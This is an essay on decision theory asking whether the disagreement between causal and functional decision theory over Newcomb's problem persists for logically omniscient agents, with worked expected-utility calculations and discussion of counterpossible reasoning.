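# Whether the disagreement over Newcomb's problem survives for logically omniscient agents

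## The two theories and the suggestion that they describe different agents

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A reliable predictor has filled a box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent then decides whether to take that box alone or to take a small sure prize as well. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the leading view among academic decision theorists, an agent should judge an option by what choosing it would cause, and CDT's adherents take both. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer view, an agent should choose whichever output of its decision function would be best, counting everything that depends on that function. FDT's adherents take only the box.

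One suggestion is that the two camps cannot settle the matter because they have different agents in mind. Causal decision theorists mostly write about ideal reasoners, who know every truth of logic and mathematics. FDT comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think of an agent as a physical system running a program, which may have to finish a calculation before it knows the result. If this difference fully explains the disagreement, the disagreement should vanish once both camps consider the same logically omniscient agent.

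### Newcomb's problem with numbers

In the version of Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). A predictor whose similar predictions have been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if the predictor expected the agent to leave box A behind. The predictor has since left. The dollars stand for utility, a numerical measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so a second million is worth as much to her as the first.

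| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two-boxer argues that the box is already full or already empty, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, as the lower figure in each column of the table shows. The one-boxer argues that, with a predictor this good, people who take one box nearly always get the upper-left outcome, while those who take both nearly always get the lower-right one.

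### Three rules for weighing an option

CDT has an older rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), which evaluates an option by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it. FDT leads to the same choice as EDT in Newcomb's problem, but its method is much closer to CDT's.

All three are rules for maximising expected utility. The agent takes the possible outcomes of an action, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up:

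EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an action, o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of outcome oⱼ, and x is whatever the agent has observed. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of oⱼ in the scenario the agent imagines when she supposes that she does a after observing x. The three theories disagree only about the hooked arrow, that is, about how to construct this scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this point to James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, who held that expected utility theorists agree on how to value prospects but differ over the epistemic standpoint from which to assess them.

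Evidential decision theorists build the scenario out of ordinary conditional probability:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

P is the probability distribution that describes the agent's beliefs. Obs and Act are variables for what she observes and what she does, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value according to P. The bar means "given that", and argmaxₐ gives the action a that maximizes the expression after it. The agent therefore considers, for each action, how well off she would expect to be if she learned that she had taken it.

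Causal decision theorists replace the learning with an intervention:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

G is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To apply do, an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the agent sets Act to a directly, recomputes only what lies downstream of Act, and leaves everything else unchanged. Her choice may well correlate with the contents of box B, since her character shaped both the choice and the prediction, but box B does not lie downstream of the choice and so keeps its old probability. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the split between EDT and CDT to the columns of the decision table. Evidential decision theorists want the columns to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal decision theorists want them to be causally independent. The columns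 "full" and "empty" are causally but not probabilistically independent of the acts, so only a causal decision theorist can choose between the two acts just by comparing them column by column.

FDT keeps the intervention and moves it:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(F = a))

F is a variable in the agent's own model of the world. It stands for the output of her decision function when that function runs on P, G and x. The decision function is the mathematical mapping from beliefs, goals and observations to an act. (F is shorthand; Yudkowsky and Soares write the variable's name out in full.) Besides causal arrows, the graph G now needs arrows from F to everything that subjunctively depends on F, meaning everything that would differ if the function had a different output. This includes the agent's act, and also the prediction if the predictor reached it by working through a model of how the agent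 reasons. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say that copies of a function give the same result "for logical rather than causal reasons". *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states the rule as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave."

The formulas also differ in how they use x, which is what the agent has seen. A causal decision theorist first updates her beliefs on x and then compares acts. In the formula for FDT, x only determines which output the agent intervenes on, so she may imagine a scenario in which she would have seen something else. In the standard problem the agent sees nothing relevant, so x makes no difference, but it would matter a good deal if both boxes were transparent.

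### What the rules yield

The chance that box B is full is 0.99 given that the evidential decision theorist takes only that box, and 0.01 given that she takes both.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point mistakenly print $999,000 for the evidential value of one-boxing. The same probabilities give $990,000, the figure they print for FDT.) For the calculation to work, she must give each option a nonzero probability beforehand, because nobody can condition on an event with probability zero.

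The FDT agent reaches the same two figures, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, by different reasoning. Whether she sets F to "one box" or "two boxes", her act follows, and so does the prediction, apart from the predictor's 1% of errors. Since the first figure is larger, she takes one box.

The causal decision theorist writes p for the probability that box B is full. Her intervention on Act does not touch it.

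One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. An agent who can follow this argument knows that a competent predictor can follow it too, so she expects the opaque box to be empty. She takes both boxes because she thinks her choice can now affect only whether she gets the thousand dollars.

Yudkowsky and Soares also state that the three rules must give the same answer if, leaving aside the output of the decision function, the act causes every correlation between it and other variables in the model. This condition normally holds for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It fails when there is a predictor, because the prediction correlates with the act but the act does not cause it. Will MacAskill makes the same point less formally in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he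 says that causal decision theorists disregard all non-causal correlations, evidential decision theorists count all of them, and functional decision theorists count some. Neither statement refers to how much logic the agent knows, so the theories appear to disagree about what depends on what, and the agent's ignorance appears to be irrelevant.

### Logical and empirical uncertainty

A poker player who does not know her opponent's cards has empirical uncertainty. Several deals are logically possible, and she has to see the cards to learn which one is actual, because she cannot work it out by reasoning alone.

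Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that logic or calculation settles. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of FDT's defenders write, gives the example of whether the googolth (10¹⁰⁰th) digit of pi is odd. A probability of one half seems sensible, even though the definition of pi fixes the digit, its parity is the same in every possible world, and a person with enough computing power could find it by calculation alone. Uncertainty about the output of a program whose code one has read is also logical uncertainty.

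A logically omniscient agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth, and of everything that follows from what it believes. Anyone who uses standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, often without saying so. Under the usual axioms, a logical truth has probability 1, and if one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. A person who is certain of the definition of pi must therefore be certain of its googolth digit. Bayesian reasoners rely on this assumption early. To judge how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, they need the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and that requires knowing what the hypothesis implies.

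No physical reasoner meets this standard. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, reports that the most common defence of it is that it binds only an ideally rational person, and argues that this defence fails on every reading of "ideally rational". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, develop an alternative: an algorithm that a computer could in principle run, which assigns probabilities to every statement of a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long computations, and improves them over time. Such a reasoner can be 70% confident of a theorem without being confused. Even if Dogramaci is right, a logically omniscient agent can still serve as a test case, because the question is what CDT and FDT imply about such an agent, not whether anyone ought to resemble one.

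A logically omniscient agent knows every logical truth, but she may not know other facts, such as which cards an opponent holds. In Newcomb's problem, she may not know whether the predictor has made a mistake this time, or whether it worked from a model of her reasoning or from a record of her past behaviour. She does know what a particular decision function outputs on a particular input, because that is a matter of logic.

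### The suggestion, strong and weak

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates the two kinds of agent with Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He is uncertain only about empirical facts, such as which game he is playing, and once he knows that, he knows what every sequence of button presses will do. Emmy acts in the real world. She is part of the world she is trying to improve and smaller than it, she cannot store a full model of it, and her choice of action is itself a fact about it. Demski and Garrabrant say that the standard theories of rational agency are mostly about agents like Alexei.

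The dispute might map onto this pair, with CDT describing Alexei and FDT describing Emmy. The formulas give this idea some support. CDT fits standard probability theory, and so it fits a logically omniscient agent. An FDT agent has to suppose that F takes values other than its actual one, and for someone who knows all of logic, those suppositions are impossible, or counterpossibles. MacAskill points to an argument that no probability function can represent them, because any probability function requires certainty about logical facts and their consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares defend such suppositions by observing that mathematicians readily reason about claims they have not yet proved or refuted. An agent who lacks logical omniscience seems to be the kind of agent for whom the value of F is likewise an open question.

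The strong form of the suggestion is that CDT and FDT agree when there is no logical uncertainty. The weak form is that logical uncertainty explains only part of their dispute.

A claim close to the strong form, but about a different pair of theories, EDT and CDT, appears in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation published by Rob Bensinger between researchers at MIRI and at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Garrabrant calls CDT "an uglier thing that gets the same answer in ideal conditions" as EDT, and adds that an agent embedded in its world faces non-ideal conditions everywhere. Demski describes how the two might converge. If the predictor knows the agent's coming action no better than the agent does, her own knowledge screens off the link between act and prediction, and an evidential decision theorist learns to take two boxes like a causal one. If the predictor knows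 it better, both may learn to take one. This argument from self-knowledge brings EDT and CDT together, but it does not follow that FDT joins them. Garrabrant says in the same exchange that FDT is centrally about a separate question, whether one thinks "I am an algorithm" or "I am a physical object", and he tentatively thinks an ideal reasoner should still identify with its algorithm.

Demski's reply to MacAskill's critique is better evidence for the weak form. He wrote that "FDT focused on the weird logical cases", and that these cases are a major part of the motivation for MIRI's work. He added that updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT proposed by Wei Dai, delivers much of what MIRI's researchers want in single-player games without supposing anything contrary to logic. An agent who follows UDT picks the policy, a complete plan for every possible observation, that looked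 best before she observed anything. Demski thinks this is enough to answer much of MacAskill's critique. If he is right, a good part of the disagreement between FDT's defenders and its critics has nothing to do with logical uncertainty, which counts against the strong form.

The suggestion also fits badly with the aims of FDT's originators. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look for a procedure that identifies the best action in theory, and they accept that nobody could run it. They consider the CDT agent impractical too, since it has total knowledge of the world and fully evaluates every possible action, but they reject CDT because they think it is the wrong ideal to approximate. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise compare their three agents in what they call the idealized setting, where each does calculations that no real agent could, because they expect bounded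 versions to have similar strengths and weaknesses. So FDT's defenders do not offer it as a workaround for reasoners with too little computing power. They could still be wrong about their own theory, because its formula might require an ignorance that they did not intend.

The strong form of the suggestion implies that CDT and FDT lead a logically omniscient agent to the same choice in every problem. In Newcomb's problem, either the functional decision theorist would now take two boxes or the causal decision theorist would now take one. A single case in which both theories give verdicts and the verdicts differ would refute the strong form. FDT's formula might also give no verdict because the agent cannot make sense of the supposition, but that would be a failure of FDT for such agents rather than agreement between the theories.

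If the weak form is right, some conflicts, or some of the arguments behind them, should disappear along with logical uncertainty, while others remain. The weak form is harder to refute than the strong one, but it is of little use until someone specifies which part of the dispute disappears. One candidate is the argument that two calculators working out the same sum must agree, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain why a prediction can depend on a choice. Another is any case in which the agent and the predictor share only the function they compute.

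Writers who think the camps are talking past each other have also offered explanations that compete with both forms. MacAskill says that FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, since he takes those two as standards for judging acts and FDT as an account of which decision procedure would be best to run. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, similarly treats FDT as a theory of what it would have been good to commit to beforehand. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, from the same month, traces the disagreement to metaphysics, for instance to whether a person might be an abstract computation rather than a particular body. On any of these accounts, teaching the agent more logic would leave the dispute largely unchanged.

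### The test

We can test whether the disagreement survives logical omniscience by removing logical uncertainty from Newcomb's problem and changing nothing else. The amounts are still $1,000 and $1,000,000, and the predictor is still 99% accurate. The agent is now certain of every logical and mathematical truth and unsure only of empirical matters, such as whether the predictor has erred or what physical condition her own brain is in. We then apply both theories' rules and compare the choices they recommend. The same procedure works for problems in which choice and outcome are linked by something other than a shared calculation, such as a medical condition, a physical duplicate of the agent, or a predictor who relies on physical traces.

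The test needs an agent who knows all the logic, as Alexei does, but who lives inside the world, as Emmy does, where others can copy her and predict her. Alexei himself is unsuitable because he differs from Emmy in two respects, since he knows all the logic and also stands outside the world he acts on. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an agent like Alexei, is uncomputable and considers only computable environments. None of those environments can contain an exact working copy of it, so they also include no predictor that simulates it perfectly. If CDT and FDT agreed about AIXI, the absence of copies might be the reason. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the complications of Emmy's life are very entangled with one another, so an agent who combines her position with Alexei's logic is artificial. But considering such an agent separates knowing all the logic from standing outside the world,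 which the suggestion treats together.

Each comparison must also fix the moment of judgment before varying anything else. If a causal decision theorist has already looked into the box and a functional decision theorist reasons as if she had not, any difference in their choices may come from the looking. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives one example where timing is enough to explain the difference and another where it is not. When both boxes are transparent, a version of CDT that chooses policies in advance takes one box, as FDT does, without any logical arrows. When the agent plays against a twin, choosing a policy in advance is not enough to make CDT match FDT, and the logical arrows make the difference. In a comment on the metaphysics essay, Dai draws a related distinction within his own theory, UDT, whose early versions update on logical facts but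 not on empirical ones.

Whether the agent now also knows her own choice depends on whether she knows which program she is running, which is an empirical fact. She could know the output of every program and still not know which output is hers.

For Newcomb's problem itself, the arithmetic provisionally suggests that the disagreement survives logical omniscience. The only probabilities in the FDT agent's expected values of $990,000 and $11,000 are 99% and 1%, which measure the predictor's reliability, an empirical matter. The causal decision theorist's p cancels out of her comparison. Neither agent uses a probability for what her own decision function will output, so knowing more logic changes none of these figures. The two agents still choose differently, provided the functional decision theorist can still suppose that F has a value she knows it does not have.

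## Why functional decision theory uses logical variables

FDT's defenders have a good argument for putting logical variables such as F into an agent's model of the world, but it works only for agents who don't know every logical truth. This limit makes it the best argument that CDT and FDT describe different agents.

### Two calculators and one sum

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, we can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky had already used a pair of distant calculators to argue for timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor. That argument relies on the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption about causal graphs.

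Under the causal Markov condition, if a graph leaves out no common causes, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. So if neither of two events causes the other, and we already know their common causes, learning about one should give us no further information about the other. For example, low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, and statisticians say that the pressure "screens off" one from the other. If two such events are still correlated after we account for every common cause in the graph, the graph is missing something.

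Suppose an observer inspects both calculators. She knows how they are wired, that they work, and that someone has keyed 6288 + 1048 into each. She has not finished the sum herself, but she has narrowed it to 7336 or 7326, depending on whether she has to carry a one, and gives each a probability of one half. Let L be the event that the left calculator shows 7336, and R the event that the right one does.

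If her model contains only physical facts, she already knows every common cause of the two displays, including the factory, the wiring and the keystrokes. The Markov condition then makes L and R independent:

P(L and R) = P(L) × P(R) = ½ × ½ = ¼

By the same reasoning, the two screens have an even chance of disagreeing, so she should be willing to pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if they do. But she knows that both calculators will show the same sum, so the ticket is worthless and her real probability for "L and R" is ½.

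Yudkowsky's repair is to add a variable S for the value of the sum, with an arrow to each display:

P(L and R) = P(S = 7336) × 1 × 1 + P(S = 7326) × 0 × 0 = ½

The model now gives the right answer and satisfies the Markov condition, since anyone who knows S learns nothing about one screen from the other. Nobody can observe S directly, so the observer has to infer it from something physical, such as a third calculator or her own pencil-and-paper calculation. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short summary of the theory, therefore calls for a causal graph with "nodes corresponding to the unknown outputs of known computations".

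Yudkowsky and Soares argue that S is more than a stand-in for some physical common cause, such as the history that calculators on Earth share. They say that two calculators on different sides of the universe would also agree, even if humans had built one and aliens the other after discovering arithmetic independently.

### The same calculation without logical ignorance

A logically omniscient observer knows that the sum is 7336. Given the same physical facts, she is certain of L and certain of R, so P(L and R) = 1 = 1 × 1, and the two events are independent. If we give each machine an independent 1% chance of a fault that makes it show something else, she assigns 0.99 to L, 0.99 to R and 0.9801 to both. This is again the product, so seeing the left screen would not change her probability for the right one. She could keep S in her model, with all its probability on 7336, but it would have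 no correlation to explain.

The correlation can return even when the observer has no logical ignorance. Suppose a technician tossed a coin and entered 6288 + 1048 into both machines if it landed heads, and 6288 + 1038 if it landed tails. The omniscient observer knows that these sums are 7336 and 7326, but not which one the technician entered, so her probabilities now match those of the observer who could not add.

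| What the observer is unsure of | P(L) | P(R) | P(L) × P(R) | P(L and R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the sum | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ½ |
| Nothing relevant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether either machine has a fault | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.9801 |
| Which sum the technician entered | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ½ |

L and R are correlated in the top and bottom rows, where the last two figures differ. In the bottom row, a physical common cause, the coin toss, explains the correlation. The correlation disappears once the observer learns how the coin landed, so she doesn't need a variable for a logical fact.

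The same holds for Newcomb's problem. If a logically omniscient agent also knew every relevant physical fact about herself and the predictor, she would find no correlation between her act and the prediction. If she did not know the condition of her own brain, she would find a correlation, but she could explain it by that condition, which the predictor examined and which leads to her act. The causal graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for a CDT agent already contains such a common cause, which they call her predisposition. The suggestion is therefore right to the extent that a logically omniscient causal decision theorist can predict the world correctly with a purely causal graph, and FDT's defenders cannot fault her for leaving out a variable that her beliefs require.

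### Types and single acts

F also marks where an FDT agent intervenes. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the difference from CDT as a difference in where the agent cuts the graph. A causal decision theorist cuts her act off from the source code that produced it, and so from the earlier source code that the predictor inspected. A timeless decision theorist cuts the logical output of her calculation off from the calculation's initial conditions.

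Yudkowsky and Soares explain the contrast using Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "the" is a type, and each "the" on a page is a token of it. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, the single act her body performs on this occasion. An FDT agent intervenes on the type, so in the scenario she imagines, every system that computes her function on the same input gives the new output.

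If the function's output changes, everything that subjunctively depends on the function changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence so that two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on it, and causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors don't subjunctively depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

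This definition does not mention anyone's uncertainty. Two machines can compute the same function whether or not an onlooker knows the result, so the dependence might hold for a logically omniscient agent even though the correlation in her beliefs has gone. The mathematics of interventions gives some support to this. In a graphical model, the joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes. A pared-down FDT model of Newcomb's problem looks like this:

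P(F, Act, Prediction) = P(F) × P(Act | F) × P(Prediction | F)

To intervene on F, the agent deletes the factor P(F) and puts the chosen output into the other two factors, so it makes no difference whether she had given "F = one box" a probability of ½ or 1. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer an objection. The objection is that a functional decision theorist is almost certain that she will take one box, and so almost certain that the opaque box is full, which seems to give her a reason to take both. They reply that she must still ask what would be true if her function output "two boxes", and in that case the opaque box would probably be empty.

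The difficult factor is P(Prediction | F). If the omniscient agent knows that her function outputs "one box", she still needs the probability of each prediction given that it outputs "two boxes". She cannot get this by conditioning, because she gives that output probability zero. (Whether any coherent probabilities exist under an impossible supposition is a further problem.) An agent with less logical knowledge has an advantage here. Levinstein and Soares note that one can partly infer what depends on her algorithm from her conditional probabilities. The correlation between the two calculators was thus also useful as evidence about where to draw the arrows.

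Suppose one calculator works out 6288 + 1048 and another works out 2 × 3668, so that both display 7336. An observer who has done neither calculation, and sees no connection between them, treats the displays as unrelated. The omniscient observer is certain of both results, but she can't tell from her probabilities whether the second display would change if the first sum came out differently. F can still mark where she intervenes, but she needs some other way to decide where its arrows go.

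Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent is given the graph. They would prefer an operator that takes any logical sentence and describes the scenario in which it is true, but they do not know how to define one. They point out that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. However, they concede that Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, while nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence.

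Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* identifies two obstacles to building such a graph. The agent has to recognise her algorithm in the physical world, even if her opponent runs it in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscures it. She also has to work out how a change in her algorithm's output would affect other algorithms, including those that model hers imperfectly. Logical omniscience would help with recognition, because whether two programs compute the same function is a question of logic. But it would not settle which program a physical object is running, a problem that MacAskill illustrates with a foreign calculator that shows minus signs where ours shows none. Nor would it help her trace the effects of a changed output, because knowing every logical truth does not tell her what would follow if one of them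 were false.

### Reasons for intervening on the function

A logically omniscient agent does not need F to make sense of her beliefs, so the case for intervening on F has to rest on how it helps her choose. FDT's defenders give several reasons for intervening on it, and omniscience affects these reasons differently.

The main argument for logical variables is that identical algorithms produce identical outputs. Soares and Fallenstein apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, who each cooperate or defect. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. When the causal graph has only a separate node for each action, an agent treats the probability p that her opponent cooperates as fixed. She expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so she defects. When Soares and Fallenstein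 add a node for the shared algorithm, with arrows to both actions, she instead compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. They conclude that she should imagine a change in the algorithm's logical output, and not merely in what her own hardware does.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a calculator to make the same complaint about CDT. They say that imagining the act changing while the decision function stays the same is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. A causal decision theorist who knows the sum can reasonably answer that a calculator showing 3159 would be broken, which is logically possible, whereas a sum of 3159 is not. One argument for timeless decision theory would have replied by appealing to the agent's ignorance. If she imagines two copies of one calculation disagreeing, she sees the contradiction at once, but if she imagines her own unfinished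 calculation coming out either way, she cannot yet see one. This advantage disappears for a logically omniscient agent, who sees every contradiction immediately.

Other reasons do not depend on ignorance. Levinstein and Soares want an agent to compare the conclusions her deliberation might reach, rather than the movements her body might make. Their slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An agent can deliberate about which conclusion is best supported without being ignorant of arithmetic, so this reason still applies if she is logically omniscient. A causal decision theorist may reply that she deliberates about what to do with the boxes in front of her.

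Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the charge that nobody can control a mathematical function. In a deterministic world, they argue, an agent's physical state allows only one act, so a causal decision theorist also compares options of which only one can happen. If this shows that FDT agents do not control the type (the function's output), it equally shows that CDT agents do not control the token (the particular physical act). The parallel is fair as far as control goes, but supposing a different output is still harder to understand than supposing a different act, because the causal decision theorist can describe her untaken act without contradicting logic.

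Proponents of FDT mainly argue that FDT agents end up with more utility. This argument also holds for logically omniscient agents, since it depends on how well the predictor anticipates each kind of agent. But a causal decision theorist can accept that FDT agents get more utility and reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a variant meant to keep these benefits without supposing anything impossible. In this variant, the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, instead of what would happen if her actual function had a different output. But the predictor modelled her actual function, so if she imagines only that she runs another one, the prediction does not change. To make it change along with her act, she must also suppose that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the other one,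 which brings back the impossible supposition.

They are less committed to the function as an object. In a footnote they say that they posit it only to simplify the exposition, that they could instead say the decision-makers depend on one another, and that they take no position on whether functions exist. They do require that the agent's act and the prediction change together in the scenarios she compares. This is a rule for evaluating options, and someone who already knows the output of every function can still adopt it, provided she can make sense of the scenarios.

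## What a logically omniscient agent can know about its own choice

FDT requires an agent to suppose that her decision function has an output other than its actual one. How hard this is for a logically omniscient agent depends partly on what she knows about herself. If she knows which program she runs, what inputs it has received, and that her hardware will not fail, she can deduce her own act, because the program and inputs logically determine what she does. If the program takes one box, she gives one-boxing a probability of 1 and two-boxing 0.

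A logically omniscient agent can be unsure which program she runs. Perhaps she has narrowed it down to two, A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.7. She knows that A takes one box and B takes two, so she gives one-boxing a probability of 0.7. This uncertainty is empirical, and to remove it she would have to read her source code or have someone scan her brain.

### Conditioning on an act with probability zero

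An evidential decision theorist evaluates two-boxing by asking how likely box B is to be full, given that she takes both boxes. By the usual definition, this probability is a fraction:

P(full | two boxes) = P(full and two boxes) / P(two boxes)

If she is certain that she will take one box, the fraction is 0/0. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Once she knows which bill she will take, she cannot calculate what the other would be worth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that learning or thinking more would not fix the error.

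Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT leaves out any act with probability 0. They credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977) with noticing that extreme beliefs can then make an evidential decision theorist do anything. If she is certain that she will take $1 rather than $100, taking $1 is the only act she evaluates, so she takes it and her belief comes true. Certainty that she will take $100 would be self-fulfilling in the same way. Both beliefs are consistent with logic, so logical omniscience does not rule out the one that leads her to take $1.

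Schwarz rejects this argument in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report on their paper. He says that many writers since Kolmogorov have held that probabilities conditional on an event of probability 0 can make sense. A dart has probability 0 of landing exactly on the horizontal midline of a board, but we can still ask how likely it is to be on the left half if it does. An evidential decision theorist could therefore assign probability 0.01 to box B being full given that she takes both boxes, and still take only one. Schwarz also sees no reason why an act with an undefined value should lose to one with a defined value.

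She would still have to justify the 0.01. If she did take both boxes, this might indicate that she had been running a different program all along, which the predictor would probably have noticed. It might also indicate that her hardware had failed at the last moment, which the predictor might well have missed. Suppose that a one-in-a-million hardware fault is the only thing that could make her depart from her program, and that the predictor, who modelled the program, could not foresee it. If she knows that her program takes one box, box B is 99% likely to be full whether or not the fault occurs:

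One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

She would then prefer two boxes, contrary to what she knows about her program. If she knows instead that her program takes two boxes, her expected payoff is $10,000 from one box and $11,000 from two, so she prefers what she expected to do. An evidential decision theorist in this position can therefore only be a two-boxer. Demski described this convergence of EDT with CDT in the exchange with Open Philanthropy.

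A small chance of error can also make her choose the worse option because she expects to. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she expects to take $1, taking $100 would be a sign that a ray had struck her and that she was about to lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1.

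### Interventions and self-prediction

A causal decision theorist never divides by the probability of her own act, so she can evaluate an act she knows she will not perform. If she knows she will take both boxes, she gives "full" a probability of 0.01 and calculates an expected payoff of $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

Self-knowledge causes trouble for a causal decision theorist in another problem, Death in Damascus, by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. She meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. He will go wherever his appointment book lists her, and the book relies on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. If she is certain that she will stay, she is certain that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better by $999,000. If she is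 certain that she will flee, staying looks better by $1,001,000. She therefore cannot follow CDT in this problem and also know beforehand what she will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a way out of the instability that Joyce endorses. The agent settles on a probability of 50.05% for staying and 49.95% for fleeing, which makes both acts look equally good to her, and then uses a pseudorandom source she cannot predict to choose between them. But a pseudorandom generator is an ordinary program, whose output looks random only to someone who has not calculated it. If a logically omniscient agent knows the generator's code and starting value, she knows which act it will select, and the instability returns. For the method to work, she must not know some physical fact, such as the starting value. Omniscience therefore affects what a causal decision theorist can do here, but it brings her no closer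 to FDT. A functional decision theorist expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she stays in Damascus to save the $1,000.

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have probabilities for her own acts while she is deliberating. Isaac Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Spohn wanted to keep such probabilities out of decision theory. One argument for their view is that betting odds cannot measure these probabilities. An agent who bets on what she will do can make sure that she wins, so the odds she accepts show what she intends to do, not how likely she thinks she is to do it. The case of the traveller in Damascus counts against their view, because she has no better guide to where Death will be than where she herself is likely to be. If she may not predict her own acts, she has to ignore most of what she knows about Death.

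If Levi and Spohn are right, an agent who knows all of logic, her program and its inputs cannot deliberate, because she would be certain of her act. We would then have to compare CDT and FDT using an agent who knows all of logic but not which program she runs. This agent also has difficulty with FDT, because even if she does not know whether she runs A or B, she knows that A takes one box.

### Two readings of "my decision function"

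In FDT's formula, F stands for the output of a particular function. If that function is A, the agent has to suppose that A takes two boxes. She gives this supposition probability 0 and knows that it could not have been true. Given a graph, she can still calculate FDT's usual figures for Newcomb's problem, but she has no reason to accept what the graph implies about the prediction in a case that logic rules out.

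In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek (2024) argues that most agents can avoid the impossible supposition. The number of planets, which is eight, could have been odd because there could have been nine planets, but the number eight could not have been odd. Similarly, "my decision function takes two boxes" is impossible if "my decision function" means the function the agent actually has, but possible if it means whichever function she has in the scenario she is imagining. Like Schwarz, Kocurek suggests the second reading, and argues that an agent who adopts it still takes one box in Newcomb's problem and stays in Damascus.

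According to Kocurek, the impossible reading matters only if the agent is certain that she would have the same function even if it had a different output, a condition called Counterfactual Robustness. Few people meet this condition. Someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or if she were so convinced of a decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. Kocurek thinks the condition may suit artificial agents with access to their own source code, which are the agents FDT's originators had in mind. But access alone does not seem to be enough, because an agent who has read her code and found program A can still think she would have had a different program if she had been a two-boxer.

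### Objections to supposing the impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares intend the impossible reading, and Schwarz has three worries about it. One is that everything follows from a contradiction. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and, within the proof, accepting whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the agent supposes in this way that FDT recommends two boxes, she must accept that box B would be empty, that it would contain a million, and that it would contain a round square.

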